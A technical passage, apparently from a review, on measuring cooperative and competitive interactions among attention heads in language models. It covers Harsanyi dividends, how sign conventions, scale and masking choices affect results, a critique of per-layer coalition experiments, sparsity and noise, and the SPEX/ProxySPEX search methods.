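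where N∖T means all the heads except those in T. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive this quantity from causal mediation analysis, the statistical study of how an effect passes through intermediate variables. *Quantifying In-Context Reasoning Effects and Memorization Effects in LLMs* (2024) has the same formula for input words and calls it the OR interaction. It also shows how the two conventions are related. If "masked" and "active" swap meanings, the OR interaction becomes a Harsanyi dividend with a minus sign in front.

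| | Both heads are needed (AND) | Either head is enough (OR) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from activating A alone, B alone, both | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Dividend | +1 | −1 |
| Damage from masking A alone, B alone, both | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Removal interaction | −1 | +1 |

A paper that reports a "positive interaction" between two heads may therefore mean either pattern, depending on its convention. The sign reverses between conventions only for groups with an even number of heads. When three heads make up the whole game, AND and OR both give +1 under either convention.

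With more than two heads, the removal interaction and the dividend of a pair also differ in size, because the removal interaction keeps all the other heads active. In the three-head example from the previous section, masking A and B together lowers the value by 2.8, masking A alone lowers it by 1.8, and masking B alone lowers it by 0.8. Their removal interaction is therefore 2.8 − 1.8 − 0.8 = +0.2, while their dividend is −0.8. A and B are partly redundant by both measures, but the redundancy is much weaker when C is active. B and C have a dividend of 0 and a removal interaction of −0.6, so they do not interact when A is masked but are complementary in the intact layer.

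A pair's removal interaction is minus the sum of the dividends of every group that contains the pair. With eight players, that sum has 64 terms, only one of which is the pair's own dividend. The dividend and the removal interaction can therefore indicate different kinds of relationship for the same pair. In the majority vote among three players, each pair has a dividend of +1 because both players are needed when the third is masked. Each pair also has a removal interaction of +1, because any one player can be spared when all three are active.

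*High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) studies the general version of this game, where the output is 1 if at least k of n players are active. Two players are complementary when exactly k−2 of the others are active, redundant when exactly k−1 are, and additive otherwise. The complementary and redundant contexts cancel in the Shapley interaction index, which is 0 for every pair when k is neither 1 nor n. The Banzhaf interaction index takes the sign of the more common context. In a layer of eight players, it is −0.14 when k = 3 and +0.14 when k = 6. The paper places the change of sign at 2k = n + 3, but counting the contexts gives 2k = n + 1. Either way, the sign depends on which context is more common, even though the pair is complementary in one and redundant in the other.

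The starting point also matters in real models. Vaidvanathan and colleagues compared two ways of scoring every attention head. One replaces the head's output in a normal run with its output from a different prompt and measures the damage. The other inserts the head's normal output into a run on the different prompt and measures the gain. The two scores differ by the interaction between the head and the rest of the model. On a subject–verb agreement task in GPT-2 small, the two rankings of heads correlated at 0.996. On the IOI task, where the model must complete a sentence with the name that has appeared only once, the correlation was 0.509 when the replacement prompt contained no repeated name. It fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

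In the same experiments, the dependence of one head on another produced interactions of both signs. Some heads in GPT-2 small, called S-Inhibition heads, help later heads avoid the repeated name. They depend on earlier heads that detect the repetition, and all 36 pairs of an S-Inhibition head and one of these earlier heads had a negative removal interaction, as expected for heads in series. Two later heads that push towards the wrong name also depend on the S-Inhibition heads. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that masking one S-Inhibition head cut the harm from each of them by about half, from 1.25 to 0.62 and from 0.83 to 0.41 in logit difference. All eight pairs of this kind had a positive removal interaction because the dependent head does harm. A positive sign is usually associated with redundancy, but these heads cannot stand in for each other.

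### The scale of the output

The two heads from the first section that each add 2 to the log-odds have a joint dividend of 0 on that scale. In probability, it is

- −0.28 when the model starts at a probability of 0.5, or log-odds of 0
- 0 when it starts at log-odds of −2
- +0.28 when it starts at log-odds of −4.

The heads work in the same way in all three cases. The sign changes because the curve that converts log-odds to probability gets steeper up to a probability of 0.5 and flatter above it. Near the bottom of the curve, the first head moves the model to a steeper part, where the second has a larger effect. Near the top, the first head raises the probability most of the remaining way to 1, so the second can add less.

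Heads with opposing effects can look cooperative. The pair in the third game, with effects of +2 and −1 on the log-odds, has a dividend of about +0.08 in probability when the model starts at 0.5. The harmful head lowers the probability by 23 percentage points on its own but by only 15 when the helpful head is active, because the logistic curve is flatter farther from 0.5.

Some dividends have the same sign on every scale that keeps the scores in the same order. The AND game always has a positive dividend, and the OR game always has a negative one. The dividend is also negative on every such scale if a head raises the score when the other is masked and lowers it when the other is active. But if each head raises the score whether the other is masked or active, the dividend is positive on some scales and negative on others, so whether the heads count as complementary or redundant depends on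 the scale.

For open-ended questions, Qu and colleagues replace log-odds with the F1 score as the value function. F1 measures the overlap between the model's answer and a reference answer, and it cannot exceed 1. If either of two heads alone is enough for a nearly perfect answer, and the fully masked model scores close to zero, the pair's dividend must be negative. The signs on these tasks are therefore not directly comparable with those on multiple-choice tasks.

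### The masking method and the prompt

The experimenter chooses what replaces a masked head's output, and this choice can also reverse the sign of an interaction. Suppose the score is the product of two numbers, one written by head A and one by head B. On the current prompt, A writes 2 and B writes 1, while their averages over the dataset are 3 and 0.

| State | Score with zeros as the replacement | Score with averages as the replacement |
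|---|---|---|
| Both masked | 0 × 0 = 0 | 3 × 0 = 0 |
| A active | 2 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 0 = 0 |
| B active | 0 × 1 = 0 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| Both active | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| Dividend | +2 | −1 |

Activating A raises its number from 0 to 2 when the replacement is zero, but lowers it from 3 to 2 when the replacement is the average. In both cases, B multiplies the change, so the dividend has the same sign as the change. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because they compare the same model with different reference states.

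Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove a general version of this for the interaction between a component and the paths that bypass it. The interaction depends on how far changing the prompt moves the component's output, how far it moves what the bypassing paths carry, and how curved the function from the residual stream to the score is between those points. The same algebra applies to two heads in one layer, because their outputs add in the residual stream. The sign can reverse if one head's replacement moves to the other side of its actual output, or if the scale of the score changes, because the scale affects the curvature. If the function is linear, every such interaction is zero.

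*Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) shows how an unsuitable masked value also creates dividends. Its example is the function w(p − 2)(q − 3), evaluated at p = 3 and q = 4. With 2 and 3 as the masked values, the only non-zero dividend is w, for the pair. With 1 and 1, the dividends are 2w for the empty group, −4w for p, −3w for q and 6w for the pair. The single interaction becomes four terms with different signs, which still add up to w.

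They propose to learn the replacement values that remove the most existing effects while creating the fewest new ones. No standard method was best on every dataset. They measured leftover and newly created effects with a score where lower is better. On images of handwritten digits, zeros scored 1.17 and averages scored 0.30, while on small colour photographs, zeros scored 0.66 and averages scored 0.80. The players in these tests are parts of an image, where a black patch may itself look like an object. Attention heads probably have the same problem, but these scores can't be applied to them.

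For attention heads, existing comparisons mostly concern the effects of single heads. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The war lasted from year 1745 to 17", which the model should complete with a number above 45. Replacing tokens in the prompt and adding random noise to the token vectors identified mostly different heads as important, with only two clearly in common. On the IOI task, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that using prompts with the two names swapped made most of the interactions disappear and raised the correlation between their two rankings from 0.509 to 0.919.

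Small changes to a prompt may have a similar effect. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, tested 50 open models on multiple-choice questions in five formats that differed only in details such as capitalization and separators. The players were the words of the question and the options, and the score was the log-odds of the correct answer. When a change of format changed the model's answer, about half of the large interactions changed sign, and only 2.7% to 6.8% kept both their sign and their approximate size. Most large interactions were also unstable when the answer stayed the same.

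In some of these reversals, the interaction came closer to disappearing than to becoming its opposite. For example, the interaction of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06. Qin and colleagues also divide each score into AND and OR interactions to get the sparsest result, and that division could change between formats too. They found that interactions among few words were the most stable. Heads may behave differently from words, but the experiment would be easy to repeat with heads, and it would show whether a pair's sign stays the same when the prompt is written differently.

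### Three heads that only work together

The sign is ambiguous because it depends on the reference state, the scale and the direction of the single effects. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) also argue that one signed number per pair cannot separate what a player contributes in every context (unique), what another player can replace (redundant), and what appears only in combination (complementary, or synergistic in their terms).

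Their proof uses the XOR function of three bits, which is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. To mask a bit, they replace it with a coin flip. If even one bit is random, the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so every coalition with fewer than three bits has a score of 1/2. With all three bits active, the score is the actual output, either 0 or 1. The dividends are therefore

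- 0 for every single bit
- 0 for every pair
- +1/2 or −1/2 for the group of three, depending on whether the output is 1 or 0.

Each pair of bits has a dividend of 0, although each bit is useless without the other two. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair half of the three-way dividend, which is +1/4 or −1/4 depending on the input. Under the usual interpretation, the bits would be complementary on half of the inputs and redundant on the other half, and the average over all inputs would be 0. The sign changes partly because the score is the raw output. If the score were the probability of the correct output, every pair would get +1/4, and a reader would correctly conclude that the bits are complementary but would not learn that all three are needed.

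As an alternative, Aghilar and colleagues split each player's effect into three parts, calculated from its effect in every context. The unique part is its smallest effect, the redundant part is its effect alone minus its smallest effect, and the synergistic part is its largest effect minus its effect alone. When effects are measured by the reduction in squared error, each XOR bit has unique and redundant parts of 0 and a synergistic part of 1/2. In the three-head example, activating A adds 1 by itself, 0.2 when B is active, 2 when C is active and 1.8 when both are. Its unique part is therefore 0.2, its redundant part 0.8 and its synergistic part 1. B can replace most of what A does alone, and C doubles A's effect, but neither fact can be read from A's Shapley value of 1.3. Aghilar and colleagues also apply the method to ten heads in GPT-2.

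The new categories still need careful interpretation when heads are harmful. In the fourth two-head game, each head has an effect of −1 alone and 0 when the other is active. This gives a unique part of −1, a redundant part of 0 and a synergistic part of 1, even though the heads only duplicate each other's damage. The negative unique part is a clue that the "synergy" appears because one head has already done the harm that the other would do.

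The XOR result is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. Aghilar and colleagues describe it as an exact failure on one small system and "not a universal impossibility statement". It concerns pair scores read on their own. For the Shapley-Taylor index, the zero scores depend on the maximum order the user chooses. With a maximum order of three, each XOR pair gets 0, but the index also includes a three-way term of ±1/2. With a maximum order of two, each pair gets ±1/6.

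A full table of dividends shows the XOR interaction as 0 for each pair and ±1/2 for the group of three. The dividends also reproduce the score of every coalition, so anyone with the full table can calculate the unique, redundant and synergistic parts, provided those are based on the same scores. This information is lost only if a study stops at pairs, which is tempting because the full table needs far more model runs.

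## Measuring every coalition in a layer of a language model

Qu and colleagues ran every coalition in a layer, taking the layers one at a time. They used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and of three Qwen2.5 models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. For one prompt and one layer of the Llama model, the procedure is:

1. Treat the layer's eight key/value groups as the players.
2. Run the model once for each of the 256 coalitions. Groups outside the coalition get almost uniform attention, while all the other layers run normally.
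3. Record the log-odds of the correct answer in each run.
4. Calculate the 256 dividends from the 256 scores.

They took 300 examples from each dataset. Eight of the datasets are classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and most of the others are multiple-choice questions about science and everyday situations. Measuring the whole model takes 8,192 runs per prompt, so 300 prompts take about 2.5 million runs, or nearly seven hours at 100 runs per second.

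Qu and colleagues plot each layer's dividends from largest to smallest. A few are well above zero, most are close to zero, and some are negative. They conclude from the near-zero values that most combinations of heads do not contribute cooperatively. They also suggest that the negative values help explain knowledge conflict (when a prompt contradicts the model's training) and the loss of old abilities during further training, but they do not test this.

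The three findings are descriptions of plots. Qu and colleagues give no threshold for "near zero", no count or share of coalitions in each category, and no error bars. Their captions also do not name the model. The heat maps of the dividends cover layers 0 to 31, which fits Llama-3.1-8B but none of the Qwen models, which have 28, 48 and 64 layers, so it is unclear how much of the evidence comes from models other than Llama.

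### Masking one layer at a time

When a coalition contains only one group, the model being scored is still nearly complete. In Llama-3.1-8B, the other 31 layers keep all 248 of their groups, and every MLP keeps working. The group is alone only within its layer, and v(∅) is the score of a model in which one layer can no longer select among tokens.

Interactions between layers still affect the numbers in this game, but they do not appear as interactions. Suppose only group A in layer 10 and group B in layer 20 affect an answer, and together they add 4 to the log-odds.

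- If either group is enough, A has a dividend of 0 in layer 10, because B is always active there. B has a dividend of 0 in layer 20 for the same reason. Masking both would remove all 4 units.
- If both groups are needed, each has a dividend of 4 in its own layer. Their dependence on each other looks like two large individual contributions.

In general, a dividend in the one-layer game is a sum of dividends from a larger game whose players are all 256 groups in the model. The sum has one term for every selection of groups from the other layers, or about 10^74 in total. The one-layer dividend correctly describes how groups in that layer interact when the rest of the model is intact, but we cannot tell from it which other layers the interaction depends on.

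Butler and colleagues give a reason to expect interactions between layers. Their players were the 96 individual heads in three neighbouring layers of the same Llama model, and their fitted model of the scores contained interactions both within and across layers.

A one-layer game can also produce near-zero dividends for reasons that have little to do with how the layer's heads combine. If the layer does not matter for the task, or if later layers compensate when it is masked, as McGrath and colleagues observed, all 256 scores are about the same and every dividend is close to zero. Ruling this out would require v(N) − v(∅) for each layer, the difference in score between leaving the whole layer active and masking all of it.

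When *HydraHead* changes one head, it holds the outputs of all later attention layers at their values from the intact run, so later heads cannot compensate. Repeating the 256 runs with later attention fixed in this way would show how many of the near-zero dividends are due to compensation.

### Key/value groups as players

Eight players per layer is correct for Llama-3.1-8B and for the two larger Qwen models, which have 40 heads per layer in eight groups of five. But Qwen2.5-7B has only four groups, according to its model card. Four players form 16 coalitions, so finding that only a few matter is much less informative for this model. Its 28 heads also cannot be divided into eight players of equal size. Either the number eight is wrong for this model, or Qu and colleagues grouped its heads in a way they do not describe.

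Treating a group as one player makes more sense the more alike its heads are. In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly each head in Llama-3.1-8B writes to the residual stream at each of about 50,000 tokens. They removed the part of each head's activity that follows the overall size of the stream, then correlated the heads with one another. The average strength of the correlation was 0.36 for heads in the same group and 0.18 for heads in different groups of the same layer. Sharing keys and values therefore makes heads more alike, but a correlation of 0.36 means that one head's activity accounts for only about 13% of the variation in another's. These correlations describe when heads are active and do not measure their effects on the answer.

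The heads in a group may also differ greatly in importance. On a task that requires finding information in a long text, *HydraHead* found that a few heads in a layer contribute substantially while many others do almost nothing. A group's dividend may therefore come from just one of its four heads.

Because the four heads in a group share the same values, a masked group sends four copies of one average vector to the output matrix instead of the four different vectors an intact group would send.

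For some heads, this average is a larger signal than their normal output. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) discusses attention sinks, which are tokens, often the first, that receive a large share of the attention although they carry little meaning. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, a head that attends almost entirely to it outputs almost nothing, and some researchers call such a head dormant. Suppose a dormant head gives 95% of its attention to the first of 100 tokens, leaving 5% for the others. Under uniform attention, the others receive 99%, so masking the head effectively switches it on.

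Masking dormant heads could make them appear to cooperate. Suppose two groups consist of dormant heads, and masking either group produces an unusual signal that makes the answer wrong. The answer is then correct only when both groups are unmasked, so the pair has a positive dividend, although neither group does anything in the intact model.

One could check for this effect by replacing a head's attention with its average pattern over a dataset, which would keep most of the weight on the first token. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) compared average patterns with uniform attention in 180 models of two or three layers and reached the same conclusions with both. This is somewhat reassuring, but the models were very small, and the comparison looked at their overall behaviour, not at interactions. The same comparison in Llama-3.1-8B would be more informative.

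### Which coalitions the distribution includes

Qu and colleagues do not specify whether the coalitions in their plots include single groups, though their definition of the dividend allows it. Including single groups would greatly affect the interpretation, because a single group's dividend is its individual effect, not an interaction between groups.

Suppose the eight groups in a layer add 2, 1, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0 and −0.5 to the log-odds, whatever the other groups do. If single groups count as coalitions, the plot shows three positive dividends, 251 zeros and one negative dividend. All three findings appear, even though the groups don't interact. The positive dividends come from groups that raise the log-odds on their own, and the negative one comes from a group that lowers them on its own.

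Qu and colleagues print the sum of the dividends for each layer beside their heat maps. Before any change to the model, this sum is negative in all 32 layers, ranging from −0.65 in layer 16 to −4.71 in layer 2. The correct sum depends on which coalitions it includes.

| Coalitions included | Number | Sum of their dividends |
|---|---|---|
| All, including the empty one | 256 | v(N) |
| All except the empty one | 255 | v(N) − v(∅) |
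| Only those with two or more groups | 247 | v(N) − v(∅), minus the separate gains of the eight groups |

The first sum should be the same for every layer, because v(N) is the score of the intact model. The second could be negative in every layer only if flattening any layer's attention improved the model's answers, which is hard to believe. The third fits best, because it is negative whenever the groups' separate gains add up to more than their joint gain. If Qu and colleagues used this sum, the negative totals are evidence that the groups' effects overlap in every layer.

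However, Qu and colleagues call the values in the heat maps "relative" dividends and do not explain the scaling. If they rescaled each layer separately, the first sum could also differ between layers, and it would be negative if the model's average log-odds were negative. The totals are therefore not conclusive. The paper links to source code, where a reader could check the scaling rule.

### How the scores combine prompts and answers

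The plots must also combine results from many prompts, but Qu and colleagues do not explain how. The natural method is to average each coalition's dividend over the prompts and then sort the averages. Another is to sort the dividends for each prompt, then average the largest values, the second-largest values and so on. The second method would produce positive values at one end and negative values at the other even if every dividend varied randomly around zero, because every prompt has a largest and a smallest dividend.

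With the first method, the averages would need error bars. If a dividend varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1, its average over 300 prompts has a standard error of about 0.06. Even if the true average were zero for all 247 coalitions of two or more groups, about 12 would have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, and about half of those would have a negative average. Qu and colleagues report that using more than 300 examples did not significantly improve the accuracy of their method for adjusting attention. This suggests that 300 examples are enough to select a useful set of heads, but it does not show that the signs of the smaller dividends are reliable.

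It is also unclear whether p is the probability of the correct label among all possible next tokens or only among the task's labels. In the first case, the log-odds depend partly on whether the model uses the expected labels at all. This could matter on TREC, where the model must sort questions into six types. The unmodified Llama model was correct 11.6% of the time, below the roughly 17% expected from guessing at random among the six labels. Some heads that appear to cooperate on such a task may only help the model answer in the right format.

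### Possible causes of the negative dividends

A negative dividend for a coalition of two groups could result from redundancy, saturation or opposition. Unless the measurement has been repeated, it could also be noise.

The scores that Qu and colleagues needed to compute the dividends can also distinguish redundancy from opposition. For any group B, they show how much activating B changes the log-odds under each of the 128 combinations of the other seven groups. If B raises the log-odds in all 128 cases, it never opposes the correct answer, and a negative dividend means only that its contribution overlaps with another group's. If B lowers them in all 128 cases, it opposes the correct answer regardless of the other groups. If B raises them in some cases and lowers them in others, its effect depends on which groups are active, and "competition" best describes this pattern. Publishing the average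 scores for all the layers of the Llama model, 8,192 numbers in total, would allow anyone to make this check.

The log-odds of the correct answer do not show which wrong answer a group favours, so each answer needs its own score. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) does something similar for a two-class classifier. With the six heads that its score ranked highest for the positive class masked, the classifier got 257 fewer positive examples right but 50 more negative ones. Those heads were evidently pushing some negative examples towards the wrong class. Recording the logit of every answer in the 256 runs would reveal the same kind of opposition between key/value groups, with no additional runs.

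Saturation is harder to distinguish from redundancy. Two groups may supply different information, yet the second may have less effect when the first is present because of how later parts of the model process their sum. For example, normalisation divides the residual stream by its size, so a group's output counts for less once another group has made the stream larger. One could test for this by fixing the normalisation factors at their values from the intact run and recalculating the dividends. If a negative dividend disappeared, normalisation would be the likely cause. Saturation inside the MLPs would need a separate test.

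Aghilar and colleagues calculated separate synergy and redundancy scores for all 45 pairs among ten heads in GPT-2 small, which took about 21 minutes on one processor. The same calculation would be feasible for Llama with eight players per layer. It would help separate groups that overlap from groups that depend on each other, but it would probably count saturation as redundancy, since both reduce what the second group adds.

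*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* provides a procedure that others could adapt to check for noise. It selects important heads using one part of the data, measures their effects on the rest, and compares these with the effects of 1,000 random draws of matched control heads. The rankings of 144 individual heads in the two parts agreed closely (rank correlation 0.974). Qu and colleagues could split their 300 prompts in the same way and compare the rankings of the coalitions. The agreement might be much weaker than for individual heads, because the dividend of a large coalition combines the errors of many scores.

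Testing the proposed link to knowledge conflict requires prompts that contain a conflict. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* examines models whose learned facts contradict the context, and relates the strength of particular attention heads to how often the model gives the factual answer. A similar experiment with dividends could compare prompts with and without a false statement, using the logit difference between the learned answer and the false one as the score. If negative dividends reflect knowledge conflict, they should be larger in magnitude when the false statement is present. But even a real conflict might not change them, because heads whose opposing effects simply add have a joint dividend of zero.

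## How sparse the interactions among heads are

Qu and colleagues conclude from their plots that most combinations of heads in a layer have dividends close to zero. If that is right, a short list of interactions could describe a layer, and researchers could look for it without running every coalition. A set of numbers is sparse when all but a few are negligible, so measuring sparsity requires a rule for what counts as negligible. For interactions among input variables, for example, Li and Zhang ignore any dividend below 5% of the largest.

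Counting the large dividends is not enough to show that interactions are sparse, because small ones can add up. Suppose a layer has eight players, and 240 of its dividends are each 4% of the largest one and have the same sign. All 240 fall below the 5% threshold, but their sum is 9.6 times the largest dividend. A stricter test sets the small dividends to zero, recalculates all 256 scores from the rest, and compares the results with the measured scores. Butler and colleagues make this kind of comparison with R², the share of the variation in the scores that a short list of interactions reproduces. Qu and colleagues have the scores they would need to calculate R² for every layer.

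### Sparse in one basis, dense in another

Sparsity also depends on the basis, which is the set of simple functions whose weighted sum reproduces the scores. Dividends use functions that equal 1 when a whole group is active and 0 otherwise, and removal interactions use functions that equal 1 when a whole group is masked and 0 otherwise. Fourier coefficients use functions that switch between +1 and −1 each time another member of the group becomes active. All three bases can reproduce every score in an eight-player game, but the number of terms needed can differ greatly. The table counts the nonzero terms among the 255 non-empty groups.

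| Score | Dividends | Removal interactions | Fourier coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each active player adds 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 if all eight are active, otherwise 0 | 1 | 255 | 255 |
| 1 if at least one is active, otherwise 0 | 255 | 1 | 255 |
| +1 if an even number are active, −1 if odd | 255 | 255 | 1 |

When all eight players are needed, the only nonzero dividend is the full group's, which is 1. The 255 Fourier coefficients all have the same size, 1/256, so no threshold can pick out a few important ones. *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (2026) points out that an AND function of d inputs needs 2^d Fourier coefficients, so most standard learning methods take time proportional to 2^d. In the last row, one Fourier coefficient is enough, but a group of k players has a dividend of (−2)^k, which reaches 256 for the full group.

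The third row matters most for attention heads. If eight heads can all stand in for one another, a single removal interaction describes the arrangement, but it produces 255 dividends of equal size. A layer with many redundant heads could therefore look dense in dividends even though its structure is simple. Conversely, if a layer affects the answer and most of its dividends really are near zero, it probably does not contain a large set of interchangeable heads.

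Including both AND and OR terms can shorten the list for a layer that contains both patterns. But there are then about twice as many terms as scores, so many different lists fit the scores exactly, and the researcher has to choose one. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024) notes that nobody has proved that such lists are sparse, although its experiments found only about 22 large interactions per image of a handwritten digit.

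The choice of basis matters less when the groups are small. A Fourier coefficient for a group of d heads converts into at most 2^d dividends, one for each subset of the group, and a dividend for d heads converts into at most 2^d Fourier coefficients. For example, 100 Fourier coefficients for pairs convert into at most 400 dividends. If heads interact mainly in pairs and triples, a list that is short in one basis will also be fairly short in the other.

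Sparsity would reduce the computation needed. *Learning Set Functions that are Sparse in Non-Orthogonal Fourier Bases* (Wendler, Amrollahi and colleagues, 2020) describes algorithms for several bases, some of which suit items that are substitutes or complements. With n players and k nonzero terms, the algorithms need at most nk − k log₂ k + k scores under mild conditions. For 32 heads and 50 terms, that is about 1,370 scores instead of 4.3 billion. The reduction depends on choosing a basis in which the scores are sparse.

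### A sparsity theorem for input variables

Ren and colleagues found that 10 to 100 dividends were enough to approximate the output of most networks they tested, but they did not prove that this must happen. They also made the dividends sparser by adjusting the values that replace masked inputs, starting from each input's average and searching nearby for values that reduced the total size of the dividends. The measured sparsity of interactions among heads could therefore depend on whether masking uses zeros, averages or uniform attention.

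*Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) proves that the number of large dividends is limited under three conditions. Scores here are relative to the output with all inputs masked.

1. Groups with more than M inputs have a dividend of zero, where M is smaller than the total number of inputs, n.
2. The average score never falls as the number of unmasked inputs rises.
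3. The average score does not drop too steeply as more inputs are masked. With m′ inputs unmasked, it is at least (m′/m)^p times the average with m unmasked, where m′ is at most m and p is a positive constant.

The proof works with averages because they involve far fewer unknowns than the individual scores. Let A(k) be the sum of all dividends of order k, and let C(n,k) be the number of groups of k inputs among n. The average score with m inputs unmasked is then

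ū(m) = Σ A(k) · C(m,k)/C(n,k), summed over k from 1 to M

The fraction is the probability that m randomly chosen inputs include a particular group of k. The third condition implies that the score with all n inputs unmasked is at most n^p times the average score with one unmasked. Ren, Gao and colleagues use this limit to show that each A(k) grows roughly like a power of n, while the number of possible groups grows exponentially.

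The last step uses the sum of the dividends of order k, A(k), to bound how many of them are large. Let η be A(k) divided by the sum of their absolute values, so that η is close to zero when positive and negative dividends nearly cancel. Then at most |A(k)|/(τ|η|) dividends of order k have an absolute value of at least τ. This bound is useful only if the cancellation is not too strong.

Ren, Gao and colleagues tested the conditions on three language models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, using ten words from each of 1,000 sentences as players. The average score rose steadily with the number of unmasked words in 85% to 90% of the sentences, and p was around 0.9 to 1.5. Of the 1,024 possible groups, an average of 29 to 51 had a dividend of at least 5% of the largest, compared with theoretical limits of 184 to 293. Sentences that violated the second condition had more large dividends, 43 to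 80 on average, but still a small share of the total.

The theorem applies to attention heads only by analogy. Ren, Gao and colleagues attribute sparsity to tasks that require a network to work on partly hidden inputs, such as a photograph of a partly blocked object. Language models do not normally work with missing heads, so there is less reason to expect their average score to fall gradually. The algebra would still apply to heads if the three conditions held. Qu and colleagues could check the second and third conditions by averaging their existing scores over all coalitions with the same number of active players.

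The first condition, on large groups, is the most doubtful one for heads. Suppose there are eight interchangeable players, and any one of them is enough to produce the full score. The average score is then 0 when none is active and 1 otherwise, which satisfies the second and third conditions, but all 255 dividends have the same magnitude. Only the first condition rules this case out. Ren, Gao and colleagues list OR relationships among many inputs as an exception to their theorem, and suggest treating each relationship as a single concept and removing it before calculating the dividends. For heads, that would remove the redundancy that researchers want to measure.

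Even if all the conditions held, the theorem would put little limit on the number of large dividends in a layer with eight players. If p is 1.2, the leading term allows A(k) to reach about 12 times the average effect of a single player. If a dividend counts as large when it exceeds a tenth of that average effect, and no dividends cancel, up to about 120 dividends of one order could be large. But there are only 70 groups of four players, and fewer of any other size.

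### How measurement error grows with order

A dividend of order k adds and subtracts 2^k scores. If each score has an independent error with standard deviation s, the variances add up to 2^k s², so the dividend's error has standard deviation 2^(k/2) s. This is 2s for a pair of heads, 4s for a group of four and 16s for a group of eight. Ren, Gao and colleagues list such noise as another case in which the dividends will not be sparse.

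If the scores contained only independent noise, the dividends would have both signs, and the largest would mostly belong to groups of six or more heads. A plot of these values might look like strong cooperation and competition. But most of them would exceed 5% of the largest, so counting the dividends above that threshold would show that they are not sparse. Plotting dividend size against group size would also help identify noise, which should grow by a factor of about 1.4 with each additional head.

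The errors are much smaller if every coalition answers the same questions. Suppose easy questions in the sample raise every score by 0.3. The dividend of any non-empty group adds as many scores as it subtracts, so the 0.3 cancels. If the errors in any two scores have correlation r, the error of the dividend is √(1−r) · 2^(k/2) s. With r = 0.99, the error at order 8 is 1.6s instead of 16s.

A single head may add more to the score on some questions than on others. If the amount it adds on each question is the same whichever other heads are active, this variation also cancels from the dividends of larger groups, leaving only the variation between questions in the interaction itself. The best way to get an error bar is therefore to calculate the dividend separately for each question and measure the spread. Combining the error bars of the 256 average scores as if the scores were independent would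 greatly overstate the uncertainty.

Rounding errors do not cancel in this way. In bfloat16, a common number format for running language models, representable values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so rounding a logit in that range causes an error of about 0.04. If these errors are independent, a dividend of order 8 has an error of about 0.6 on one prompt. Averaging over 300 prompts reduces this to about 0.03.

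Noise also makes it hard to find dividends without running every coalition. *Learning to Understand* (Kang, 2024) presents an algorithm that recovers K nonzero dividends among n players from a number of scores roughly proportional to K times n, and it includes a version designed to tolerate noise. But *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports that this algorithm fails in practice because noise grows too much in the dividend basis, and uses Fourier coefficients instead. With eight players, each Fourier coefficient is an average of 256 scores with plus or minus signs, so its error is only s/16.

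Part of this advantage comes from the smaller scale of Fourier coefficients. A fairer comparison uses the Banzhaf interaction, which for a pair is four times the coefficient. Its error is s/4, compared with 2s for the pair's dividend, because it averages over 64 contexts and the dividend uses only one.

### Searching for interactions among 96 heads

Kang and colleagues' method, SPEX, searches for large Fourier coefficients using a structured set of masks. The scores from these masks give sums of coefficients, and if the coefficients are sparse, many of these sums contain only one large term. To find which group that term belongs to, SPEX switches chosen players between masked and active in every mask, which reverses the term's sign if the group contains an odd number of those players. It then uses an error-correcting code, like those used to send messages over a noisy channel, to identify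 the group from the pattern of signs. The search takes about 20,000 model runs for 100 players.

Butler and colleagues' method, ProxySPEX, needs about a tenth as many runs because it assumes that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that a large interaction usually comes with large interactions among its subsets. They tested this assumption with words and image patches as players, listing the groups with the largest Fourier coefficients. For a typical group on the list, more than 80% of the subsets with one member fewer were also on it.

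They then applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. The players were the 96 heads in three neighbouring layers, and the experiment covered the first three layers, layers 14 to 16 and the last three layers separately. The task was the US history section of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams. For each block of layers, the procedure was:

1. Choose 5,000 random sets of heads to keep active.
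2. Replace the outputs of the other heads with zeros, and record the model's accuracy on 120 questions.
3. Fit boosted decision trees to the 5,000 accuracies. Each tree predicts accuracy from whether particular heads are active, and each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.
4. Convert the trees into Fourier coefficients.
5. Use the coefficients to choose which heads to keep when pruning the model to a given size.

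The conversion in the fourth step is exact. Where a tree splits on whether head A is active, a group that doesn't contain A has one coefficient from each branch. The average of the two is the group's coefficient for the whole tree, and half their difference is the coefficient of the group with A added. Repeating this from the leaves back to the first split gives all the tree's coefficients, and adding these across trees gives the coefficients of the fitted model. Collecting the 5,000 accuracies took about two and a half hours per block on one graphics processor.

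Butler and colleagues compared their pruned models with two alternatives on the remaining 111 questions. One was LASSO, a linear regression that gives each head its own effect, sets weak effects to zero and ignores interactions. The other was the best of 5,000 random sets of the required size, judged on the first 120 questions. ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy than both in every block and at all three pruning levels they tried, so the interactions in the fitted trees seem to help predict which heads can be removed. One could test this by deleting the interactions from the fitted model, pruning with its single-head effects alone, and measuring how much of the advantage over LASSO disappears.

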